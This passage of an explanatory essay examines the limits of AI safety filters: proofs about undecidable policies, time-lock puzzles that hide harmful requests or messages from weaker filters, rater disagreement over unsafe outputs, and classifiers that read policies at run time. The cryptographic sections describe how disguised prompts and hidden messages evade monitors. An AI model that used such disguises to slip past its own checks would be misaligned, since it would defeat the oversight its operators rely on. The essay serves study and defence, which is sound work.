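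The theorems also don't account for how often mistakes occur. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many strings that nobody ever sees. For any pattern of ordinary use, some finite collection of outputs accounts for more than, say, 99.9 percent of traffic. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs in this collection never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1 percent of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, even an undecidable one. But building it requires classifying every output in the collection correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for all collections.

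The same caution applies to a related proof about prompts. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built on Gödel's theorems to prove that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. A developer can't infer from this how long an attacker would need to find that prompt.

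### The expected loss from attacks

Attackers don't choose outputs at random, so a tiny average error can be expensive. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the cost. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use of the model is an attack, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the filter, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss that such an output causes. Then

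$$\text{expected loss per use} \geq \alpha \, \sigma \, \lambda.$$

Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, 5 percent of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1,000,000. The expected loss is at least $0.0001 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 5$, or $5 a use. Successful attacks make up 5 uses in a million, so the filter could be right 99.999 percent of the time and still have an average cost of at least $5 a use. At 100,000 uses a day, that means 10 attacks a day, one success every two days on average, and an expected loss of at least $500,000 a day.

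If a success costs $1,000, the bound falls to half a cent. The same error rate can therefore be adequate for one harm and ruinous for another, so a developer can't judge a filter by its error rate alone. Under the original assumptions, reducing $\sigma$ from 5 to 1 percent saves at least $4 a use if each success really costs the minimum loss. That saving is a reason to accept a good many false positives, although the formula leaves out their cost.

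All three numbers are assumptions, and $\sigma$ is the most likely to mislead because it depends on the attacker's persistence. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. A developer who measures $\sigma$ on a fixed set of old attacks may get a value close to zero and still learn little about an attacker who adapts to the filter.

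The bound also holds for decidable policies, so it applies to structured checks even when their rules are simple. If a check is sound, $\sigma$ is zero for outputs that violate its rule. Harms the rule doesn't cover, such as a leak through a forwarding address, still cause losses.

Sound filters for undecidable policies block infinitely many permitted outputs, and Amer and colleagues argue that these errors can do harm. A research tool might withhold a hypothesis that somebody needs to find a remedy, and a security tool might exclude an unfamiliar way of recognising a vulnerability. They don't claim that any real filter has done either, but their point is a good argument against extreme caution. A filter that blocks everything about poisons, for example, also blocks a warning that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed.

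They advise against requirements of the form "the system must never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. Such a requirement should instead state a tolerated error rate and the expected kinds of use and adversary. "The system must never send a payment" can stay as it is, because a monitor can enforce it.

### Filters with less time than the model

A decidable rule can still take too long to check. The search in the proof could run for longer than the age of the universe, whereas a real filter has perhaps a second. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) study what a filter can do when it has less computing time than the model it protects. The paper is the conference version of their 2025 preprint, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

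The proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that the sender can make quickly but anyone else can open only after a set amount of computation. Using more computers doesn't shorten this computation. In the 1996 version that the proofs use, opening the puzzle means repeatedly squaring a number $r$ to get $r^{2^t} \bmod n$. This takes $t$ steps in a row unless one knows the two primes whose product is $n$, as the sender does.

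Cryptographers assume there is no faster way to open these puzzles, because decades of work have failed to find one, but they haven't proved it. The results of Ball and colleagues depend on that assumption.

The theorem about prompts relies on the fact that people can phrase a harmless request in many ways, and their choice of wording is partly random. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like random digits, then uses those digits to choose the wording of a harmless request. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless request, but the model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it has to pass both or block both.

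This fills a gap in the 2023 transformation theorem, whose proof never produced a disguise that was both short to describe and indistinguishable from ordinary prose. It also removes the need for a secret shared by the user and the model. If they do share a secret key, the preprint proves the stronger result that even filters with much more time than the model fail.

If opening the puzzle takes $t$ steps, the theorem covers only filters that take fewer than about $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some $\varepsilon$ below 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and $t$ were a trillion, it would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million steps. Ball and colleagues point out that commercial filters are much smaller than the models they protect, citing Llama Guard 4, which has around 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But the theorem doesn't cover a filter that needs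 a tenth of the model's computation, because such a filter takes more than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps once $t$ is large. The practical warning therefore seems to me only partly right, and it is safer to take the theorem as evidence about very large gaps in computation between filter and model.

The proof also uses a strange model, built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues concede that such models behave in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner", but reply that an outsider, such as a regulator who can't inspect a model's weights (its parameters), needs a filter that works for every possible model, and one bad model rules that out. They also cite a precedent from cryptography, in which an attacker stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 through a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

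The reply is convincing for the regulator but much less so for a developer, because the developer trained the model and has no reason to suspect that it contains a puzzle solver. Ball and colleagues also report small experiments in which disguised requests usually passed two lightweight filters more often than plain ones. These results support the general worry about weak filters, but the disguises were much simpler than the construction in the proof.

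### Harm that nobody can look up

The theorem about output filters holds even for filters with more computing time than the model. It assumes a harm measure that scores every output, with zero for harmless outputs and higher numbers for worse ones. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure while the system is running, although both may have been trained on examples of its scores. Ball and colleagues interpret the measure as the world itself, where the harm an output does becomes known only after somebody has used it.

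For any model, the proof constructs a second model of similar speed and a matching harm measure. The second model hides messages locked in puzzles inside ordinary-looking outputs, and the harm measure solves the puzzles and rates each output by the message inside. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the safe outputs of the original model. But the harm measure is designed to suit the attack, so the proof does not show that real harms are hidden this way.

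The paper notes that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it is, or nearly so, with a poison recipe in plain English. Its example of a difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop clients with certain characteristics. That harm may become visible only months later, so a filter would have to predict it. The theorem is realistic mainly because the recipient can spend a week on an output that a filter has only a second to examine.

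Restricting the form of outputs can block the paper's construction, which only works if outputs vary enough to hold a puzzle. The paper doesn't pursue this option. A choice among 1,000 templates carries about 10 bits, far too few for a puzzle that takes any real effort to solve. An attacker might try to spread a puzzle over many outputs, but the theorem covers only one output at a time.

### Judgement inside the model, enforcement at the boundary

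Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. In their view, filtering requires about as much computation as the model itself, plus access to its architecture and weights. In the preprint, they put this more philosophically, arguing that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They also question the response of building a bigger filter. If the filter is as capable as the model, why not use the filter instead, and who makes sure that the filter is safe?

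The theorems support only part of this conclusion. They show that a weak external filter fails for some models, so a guarantee that covers every model requires access to the internals, but they don't show that such access is sufficient. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations have this access, but nobody has derived a guarantee from it.

The limits of decidability also apply when judgement is built into the model. Amer and colleagues prove that if no program can list exactly the permitted strings, a model that never produces a forbidden string, and so needs no filter, can't produce infinitely many of the permitted ones. No program can list exactly the programs that never send a payment, so a model that writes only such programs can't write all of them.

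Amer and colleagues conclude instead that developers should control an agent's actions at the boundary of the system and rely less on judging the text that requests them. The two groups' advice does not conflict, because they are worried about different harms. Suppose an attacker hides a payment request inside a time-lock puzzle, and the filter passes it. When the model opens the puzzle and tries to pay, the monitor stops the payment. The monitor never reads the request, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker hid it. The cryptographic results therefore give no advantage to an attacker who needs an action that a monitor can detect and stop.

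If the hidden request is for a poison recipe, the monitor can detect only that the assistant is displaying text. Ball and colleagues write that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately "to execute it in the world", but that is too late to prevent a poisoning. A developer therefore has to rely on a judgement made beforehand, inside the model or next to it, and someone has to measure and accept its error rate.

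Both papers take the standard of harm as given. One assumes a fixed set of forbidden strings and the other a measure that gives each output a single number. Shafi Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, is less sure that such a standard exists. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says she doesn't know what aligning a model with human values means, because those values "seem to be a moving target". If two careful people disagree about whether an output is harmful, no filter can match both their judgements, however much computing time it has.

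## How far people disagree about which outputs are unsafe

A classifier learns what "harmful" means from labels, and most labels come from *raters* (some papers call them annotators), whom companies pay to mark outputs safe or unsafe. Usually three to five raters label each item. With so few ratings, a developer can't tell whether a split vote means that a rater was careless, the question was vague, or people hold different views. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore collected roughly 70 to 120 ratings for each of 1,340 chatbot conversations.

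### How the DICES ratings came about

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000, each at most five turns long, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Disagreement about them is weak evidence of disagreement about ordinary conversations, since presumably nobody would object to most of those.

The larger sample has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India, each of whom rated only part of it. In the smaller sample, 123 American raters each rated all 350 conversations. Half of those conversations were already labelled "unsafe" and half "safe". Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104.

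These raters judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 criteria covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) counts a reply as unsafe for a rater who answered "unsafe" on at least one criterion, so two raters can reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons.

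### One reply, 104 verdicts

In one conversation, the user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Thirty-six percent of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence made Black raters more sensitive to the reference.

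An ordinary labelling project would have asked about three people and kept the majority answer. If each rater independently answers "unsafe" with probability $p$, at least two of three do so with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.36$ this is about 0.30, and for $p = 0.70$ about 0.78. The same calculation works for larger panels.

| Raters drawn from | Share who answer "unsafe" | Chance that a majority of 3 does | Chance that a majority of 25 does |
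|---|---|---|---|
| White raters | 36% | 30% | 7% |
| All 104 raters | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Black raters | 70% | 78% | 98% |

A panel of three raters from the whole pool would disagree with the pool's majority more than a third of the time. A developer can make this less likely by hiring more raters, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement between Black and White raters. With 25 raters from each group, the White panel almost always passes the reply and the Black panel almost always flags it.

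The groups are so small that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also chose the conversation to illustrate disagreement.

### What a classifier learns from the labels

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on many replies like this one, each with a label from three raters. Training rewards scores that match how often the label "unsafe" occurs, so a well-trained classifier would score such replies near 0.30 if the labels came from the first group and near 0.78 if they came from the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would pass the reply in the first case and block it in the second, even if the developer used the same code and texts for both.

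Majority voting also exaggerates the difference between the two groups. In the first, 36 percent objected but the score is 0.30, while in the second, 70 percent objected but the score is 0.78. A developer therefore can't read the score as the share of people who would object.

The choice of raters also affects how good the filter looks in tests, because false positives and false negatives are errors relative to somebody's labels. A filter that blocks the lynching reply agrees with 61 of the 104 raters, or 59 percent, which is the highest accuracy any filter could reach on this reply when measured against individual ratings. If the developer tests the filter on labels from the same small group that supplied the training labels, its accuracy may look excellent because it imitates that group well.

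### Group differences and individual differences

To find out how typical such splits are, Homan and colleagues analysed all 1,340 conversations, with about 101,000 ratings from 252 people. They couldn't treat every rating as separate evidence, because 350 ratings from one strict young man, for example, would be strong evidence about him but very weak evidence about young men in general.

They therefore used a *multilevel model*, a regression that gives every rater and every conversation its own term. In simplified form, the score for rater $i$ and conversation $j$ is

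$$\text{score}_{ij} = \alpha + a_i + c_j + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k + \epsilon.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a common starting point, $a_i$ is the rater's personal strictness, $c_j$ is how objectionable raters in general find the conversation, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining noise. Each $X$ is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient $\beta$ measures how much membership adds to the score after the other terms account for individual strictness and content. Two cut-off points then divide the score into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The model is Bayesian, so it starts with loose assumptions about the coefficients and uses the ratings to narrow each one to a range of plausible values. That range stays wide for small groups, such as the ten Indigenous raters.

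Raters' individual strictness mattered nearly as much as content. In the model without demographic terms, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.3 times the odds of giving a more severe rating, while a conversation one standard deviation worse than average multiplied the odds by about 2.4. When Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age and education, the figure for raters stayed between 2.2 and 2.5, and the share of variation explained by the whole model rose only from 0.588 to 0.604. So most of the disagreement was between individuals, including those of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

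The lynching conversation is also not typical of the gap between Black and White raters. In the version that adds each demographic variable separately, Black raters' odds of objecting, averaged over all conversations, were 1.14 times those of White raters, with a plausible range of 0.78 to 1.70, which includes no difference. For South Asian raters the ratio was 3.1, with a range of 2.2 to 4.4. The pattern is more complicated in a further version that lets the variables interact. In that version, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to object, and East Asian women were less likely.

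Younger raters objected more often overall (one passage of the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake). But 67 percent of the oldest group called the lynching reply unsafe, compared with 55 percent of the youngest. A developer therefore can't infer how a group will judge a particular reply from how strict that group is on average.

### What written guidelines can settle

Some disagreement disappears when raters get clearer instructions. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) studied whether Meta's Llama 2 models refused harmless requests more often when a request contained, for example, a Muslim name. They sorted 21,504 outputs by hand into six categories, including "answer", "refusal to answer" and "harmful refusal" (a refusal whose explanation is itself prejudiced). Two people labelled each output, and a third resolved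 disagreements.

The team wrote its guidelines only after labelling part of the outputs. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the two labellers disagreed on about 8 percent of outputs before the guidelines existed and about 3 percent afterwards.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The labellers were mainly the researchers themselves, and they had more practice by the time the guidelines existed. Nobody randomly assigned outputs to labelling with or without guidelines. Both rates are low partly because about three quarters of that model's outputs were plain answers, which are easy to recognise. Only a minority of the disagreements were about harm. Chehbouni and colleagues list 45 cases in which the labellers differed over whether a refusal was harmful, and 159 in which they differed over whether an answer was complete or made sense.

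A guideline may make labellers agree without resolving their underlying disagreement. In one case, a model wrote that a man named Tanaka never visited Lebanon because he was too busy working as a ninja. A labeller with an East Asian background marked this as harmful, but a North African labeller did not. A rule such as "jokes that rest on an ethnic stereotype are harmful" would probably have produced agreement, but only because somebody had already decided the question in the first labeller's favour.

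When raters are given guidelines, their agreement measures how consistently they apply a rule, which they can do even if they think it is wrong. This consistency is still useful to a developer because it gives the classifier a definite rule to learn, and the developer can defend that rule in public or change it.

### Error, unclear rules and different values

When raters disagree about whether an output is unsafe, a developer needs to know whether guidelines would help. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to find out by using each rater's past labels to infer the rules that the rater seems to follow. They don't ask the raters directly because people often explain their own decisions inaccurately.

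The researchers first use language models to list concepts that matter for safety and record which ones occur in each conversation. For DICES, the concepts also describe conduct, such as "the chatbot changes the subject". They then fit a small set of rules to each rater's labels. Every rule has the form "unsafe if these concepts occur together", and a conversation that triggers no rule counts as safe. Because all the rule sets use the same concepts, the researchers can compare them directly with each other and with a rule set fitted to expert labels.

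On DICES, they describe three sources of disagreement:

- *Error.* Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something vile, although the chatbot's reply was harmless and the task was to rate the reply. Better training and quality control should fix this.
- *Unclear rules.* Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle either point. The developer can decide and write the answer down.
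- *Different values.* When a user argued that the Earth is flat, the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. Clearer wording alone can't resolve such a difference, so the developer has to deliberate about whose view to follow.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp line between disagreement caused by unclear rules and disagreement caused by different values. For example, someone has to decide whether changing the subject is an adequate reply to a racist remark, and people with different values will want the rule clarified in different ways.

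Differences in values are also hard to distinguish from differences in knowledge. Raters with a college education objected to a reply that seemed to recommend tea for a cough, while raters with less schooling accepted it. They might disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, or only about whether tea is a reasonable remedy. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree on but not why.

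The inferred rules are approximations. In the paper's abstract, the researchers claim more than 80 percent accuracy in predicting the labels of language models that acted as raters, but their tables show 71 to 83 percent. In a controlled test, the method recovered a planted difference between a simulated rater who ignored weapons and one who ignored drugs. For DICES, the researchers count ratings from all 123 people, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, so they may overstate how often raters who pass an ordinary quality check make errors.

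### Whether some topics divide people less

We might expect people to agree more about whether bomb instructions are unsafe than about whether an ethnic joke is. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) partly tests this with generated images. Its 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, judged about 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. On average, 32 of these raters and five experts trained in safety policy judged each image-prompt pair.

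The experts had called an image safe noticeably more often when the recruited raters objected to it as biased than when they objected to violence or sexual content. So disagreement was highest for bias, but the experts also objected to the violence in many images that the recruited raters found harmless.

The three categories don't separate out weapons instructions or child abuse. Oesterling and colleagues come closer, with answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances, but their raters were five language models. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers. The disagreement may come more from missing rules than from the topic, since the dataset has no detailed guidelines. A narrow domain with agreed written rules, such as the one covered by Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests, should produce less disagreement.

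Severity is a poor substitute for topic in predicting whether people will agree that a reply is unsafe. Homan and colleagues also had experts grade how harmful many of the conversations were. The estimated chance that an Indigenous woman would call a reply unsafe was 20 percent for conversations graded benign and 53 percent for those graded extreme. For White women, the estimates differed by only 11 percentage points. The estimates for Indigenous women rest on very few people. Neither group came near unanimity, even on the conversations graded extreme.

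People may therefore agree more about recipes for poison than about stereotypes. These studies offer some support for this but did not measure it. Before relying on such agreement, a developer should collect ratings on the specific topic.

### From many ratings to one verdict

A filter has to pass or block each output, however divided the raters are. Most developers use the majority vote, which takes little work and removes many careless errors, but the result depends on who the raters are. White raters made up 24 percent of the 104 people who judged the lynching reply. If they had made up 60 percent, and each group had answered "unsafe" at the same rate, the overall share of "unsafe" answers would have fallen from 59 to about 48 percent, which is no longer a majority.

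A majority verdict also hides objections shared within one group. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules for spotting conversations that they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding those rules to the majority's, so that the filter flags whatever any group considers harmful. But the added rules can only make verdicts stricter. They don't help a group that thinks the majority blocks too much, perhaps because the filter removes slang its members use among themselves, and they may block more of that group's speech.

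Aroyo and colleagues instead publish the ratings in DICES as a distribution. A developer can train a classifier to predict, for example, that 59 percent of people will object to a reply, and can then distinguish a reply that divides people from one that everybody mildly dislikes. The developer still has to choose a threshold, because the ratings don't determine whether a reply that 36 percent of readers object to should be blocked for the rest. The distribution also describes only the people whom the developer recruited, and Aroyo and colleagues deliberately balanced the groups in DICES instead of matching the population.

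Because large pools are expensive, developers may want a language model to predict the distribution. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 sets of human answers. Their measure is based on total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In its basic form, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P, Q)}{\text{TVD}(P, U)}\right),$$

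where $P$ is the distribution of human answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ gives every answer the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 100, and spreading the probability evenly scores 0.

Predicting that everyone will give the majority answer works badly when people are divided. On the lynching reply, a model that predicted everyone would say "unsafe" would get the most common answer right. But its prediction would be about 0.41 away from the human answers, while the even spread is only about 0.26 away, so the model would score about −61.

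Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Hu and colleagues tested, scored 40.8. Newer models may do better, but greater capability might not remove one cause of error that the paper identifies. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved predictions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people were split. A developer would want simulated raters mainly for the split cases.

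The remaining option is to choose openly whose view counts. Companies already do this when they let their own policy experts set the reference labels. The effect of this choice is hard to predict. Rastogi and colleagues report that for 25 percent of the images, most experts judged the image safe but the diverse raters judged it unsafe, whereas in the earlier text study the experts were stricter. The diverse raters' objections often concerned stereotypes, which suggests a gap in the policy the experts had learned to apply.

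A developer could instead give more weight to the people an output is about. For the lynching reply, that would mean following the Black raters and blocking it. This has some moral appeal, since they would bear most of the harm, but 30 percent of them did not call the reply unsafe. Individuals differ a lot within every group, so the developer would still have to settle disagreements inside whichever group it chose. Many outputs also affect several groups at once, and people outside the company may reasonably ask who gave the developer the authority to rank those groups.

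## Filters that read the content policy at run time

The rules can change even after a developer has decided whose view of harm to follow. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, including subliminal manipulation, as Kang, Chen and colleagues note in *POLY-GUARD* (2025), a collection of test cases based on official rules. On 24 March, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced safety policies for products that teenagers use. OpenAI also had to adapt one of its own policies to account for later changes when it tested new filters on examples from 2022, according to its *Technical Report* (2025).

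Such a change leaves every existing text as it was, but moves some texts from allowed to forbidden or back.

### Why a new rule needs new labels

Most classifiers can't follow a policy change directly because they learn only from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they never receive the policy itself and have to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, some labels become wrong, so the developer has to correct them, collect examples of anything new, and retrain the classifier.

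Suppose a company's classifier allows advice about crash diets, and the company decides to forbid such advice to users under 18. The existing labels don't show which "safe" examples concern crash diets, so people have to review those examples again to separate crash diets from ordinary food advice. Lowering the threshold won't help. If the classifier scores crash diets at 0.02 and essays about war at 0.10, any threshold low enough to block the diets also blocks the essays.

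Some classifiers allow small changes without retraining. For example, operators of Llama Guard, Meta's family of filters, can exempt any of its 14 categories but have to retrain it for structural changes (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*).

Retraining can also make a classifier worse at things it already did well. Kang and colleagues tested four successive versions of Llama Guard on rules from Instagram. They measured F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really break the rules):

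$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The average F1 over 23 kinds of violation rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. But it fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth on hate speech, which every version was meant to catch.

### Sending the policy with the text

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. For each check, the developer's program sends the model a written policy and the text to classify. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. The developer decides how to act on that verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, and the next check uses the new version.

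The models still depend on human labels, but they learn from them how to apply policies in general, so a developer with a new policy doesn't need thousands of new examples. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based the released models, by rewarding it when its verdicts under a given policy matched those of human experts.

The mail assistant from the earlier example drafted a reply telling a supplier that a rival charges 11 percent less. The company might have either of these policies:

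- *Policy A.* Mails to suppliers may mention competing offers as long as they don't name the competitor.
- *Policy B.* Mails to suppliers must not reveal what another supplier charges.

Under policy A, the filter passes the mail because it finds a competing offer but no competitor's name. Under policy B, it should block the same mail. The mail contains no price in euros, but the supplier can work out the competitor's price from its own. If the supplier charges 40 euros, the competitor charges 35.60.

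Colleagues who disagree about whether it is fair to bargain this way can still agree on which policy is in force. The filter now checks only whether an output breaks the rule, not whether it is harmful, and the company is responsible for the rule. But applying policy B still requires interpretation, because a filter could reasonably not count a percentage as a price. The company could add "including percentages", but the assistant might then write "we have had a better offer", and the filter would have to classify whether that reveals what the rival charges.

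### Training a filter on changing rules

A model may ignore the policy it receives because it has already learned to treat certain content as unsafe. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Ant Group describe how they trained a filter for text and images, also called SingGuard, to counter this problem.

Bai and colleagues took content with a known label, edited the rule, for example by widening its scope or adding an exemption, and worked out the correct label under the edited rule. The same content therefore appeared in training as both safe and unsafe. They also reworded and reordered the rules, and sometimes supplied only an irrelevant rule, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar titles or positions. Other language models did much of the labelling, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't fully remove those models' biases.

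When SingGuard reasons at length, it goes through the active rules one by one and records whether each is broken, not broken or not applicable. An "unsafe" verdict has to name a broken rule. If no active rule covers the content, the correct verdict is "safe", however dangerous the content may be. For example, SingGuard should label a poison recipe "safe" if none of the operator's rules covers it.

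The filter has three modes, which differ mainly in how much it writes. In fast mode, it gives only a verdict and the name of any broken rule, which takes 0.43 seconds per item on average. In slow mode, it writes out its reasoning first, which takes 7.28 seconds. In hybrid mode, it begins with one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and calculates its confidence in that word from the probabilities of the two, as for the OpenGuardrails score. If the confidence reaches a threshold set by the operator, the filter stops there. Otherwise, it writes out its full reasoning and may change its verdict. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, it would reason further about an item it called "safe" with a confidence of 0.75. Hybrid mode took 0.67 seconds on average, so if full reasoning took the usual 7.28 seconds, the filter used it for fewer than one in ten items. The time saved depends on the confidence score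 being reliable, and Bai and colleagues say it may not be for unfamiliar content.

A model that has already written "safe" tends to produce reasoning that justifies that label. To counter this, the researchers added a second stage of training that rewarded correct final answers but left the opening word out of the update. This gave the model more freedom to correct a poor first guess.

They tested the result on 2,000 examples with changed rules, 500 for each kind of change. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for SingGuard and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size as the largest SingGuard.

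| Status of the content | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden before and after the change | 52% | 76% | 76% |
| Allowed before and after | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| Newly allowed | 74% | 68% | 72% |
| Newly forbidden | 38% | 54% | 57% |
| Average | 65% | 72% | 74% |

The row for newly forbidden content matters most after a new ban. Even in slow mode, SingGuard passed 43 percent of the content that the new rule forbade. It was also slightly worse than the general model at allowing content that a relaxed rule now permitted, so part of its advantage comes from being stricter overall. Editing the policy takes a minute, but that alone gives a developer little reason to think the new rule works.

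### Accuracy and cost on text

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text, by giving it several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if the model's verdicts matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3 percent of texts and Safety Reasoner on 52.2 percent. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, a much more capable general model, was correct on 43.2 percent.

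These figures understate accuracy on each policy, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, 46.3 percent would correspond to about 86 percent accuracy on each. That is good enough to sort posts for human review, but a poor basis for blocking them automatically.

On two older public collections, each with one set of rules, the larger model's F1 scores were 83 and 79. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. If a rule is stable and the developer can afford the labels, a trained classifier may therefore be the better choice.

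Ordinary classifiers are also useful because they need less computing. The larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, runs on a single data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's download page, but reasoning about every message on a large platform takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16 percent of its total computing for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to flag related content, then applies Safety Reasoner only to what they flag. In some cases the reasoning runs in the background while the user continues, and OpenAI intervenes later if it finds a problem.

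This arrangement brings back part of the original difficulty. The small classifiers have fixed subjects, so a new rule about crash diets has no effect on messages that none of them sends to the expensive model. To apply the rule to those messages, the developer has to train another small classifier or send much more traffic to the expensive model.

### The same image under different policies

A filter can score well overall without following the policy at all. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by keeping the content fixed and changing only the policy. The test uses images, so its scores don't transfer directly to text, but it isolates the problem better than OpenAI's combined score does.

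The test has 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as schools, news archives and online shops. Each image appears with between seven and eight combinations of policies on average, giving 2,000 cases. All but three of the images are allowed in some cases and forbidden in others. For example, a photograph of a boxing match is allowed under a social-media policy that exempts combat sports but forbidden under a school policy.

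To produce the labels, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a combat sport. A majority vote settled disagreements, and a program then applied each policy as a fixed rule about those facts. When a policy changes, the researchers can rerun the program without having the images examined again. The program is a structured check applied to the results of content judgement, and it works only if the new rule concerns facts the models have already recorded. All three models agreed on 97.5 percent of the facts, but any mistake they share can still affect the labels.

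The main score uses pairs of cases that have the same image and type of risk but opposite correct verdicts. A filter gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right. This reveals filters whose ordinary scores are misleadingly high. Half of the cases are forbidden, so a filter that blocks everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is therefore 67 out of 100, but its score on the pairs is zero.

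Several existing filters come close to that pattern. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, built for moderation, had an F1 of 59 but a pair score of 3. It evidently recognised risky images but almost never changed its verdict when the policy changed. Llama Guard 4 had a pair score of 2. Large general models did better, with GPT-5.4 at 46 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 51, but still failed about half the time.

Song and colleagues trained their own filter on matched examples, each showing one image with a policy that forbids it and another that allows it. The training penalty for such a pair is

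$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - (s_{\text{forbid}} - s_{\text{allow}})\bigr),$$

where $s_{\text{forbid}}$ and $s_{\text{allow}}$ are the model's scores for the verdict "unsafe" under the two policies, and $m$ is the gap the researchers want between them. If $m$ is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. The model can't reduce it by becoming stricter or more lenient about the image in general, because that moves both scores together. It has to respond to the difference between the policies.

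The larger version of their filter scored 72 on the pairs. Without this penalty, its average F1 fell from 77 to 59. But the training and test policies share a style and a labelling method, which gives the filter an advantage over the others. Its accuracy dropped from 86 to 70 percent on policies it had not been trained on, while Gemini reached 78 percent on the same cases. A filter meant for future rules should be judged mainly on unfamiliar policies, where the specialised filter's lead is much less clear.

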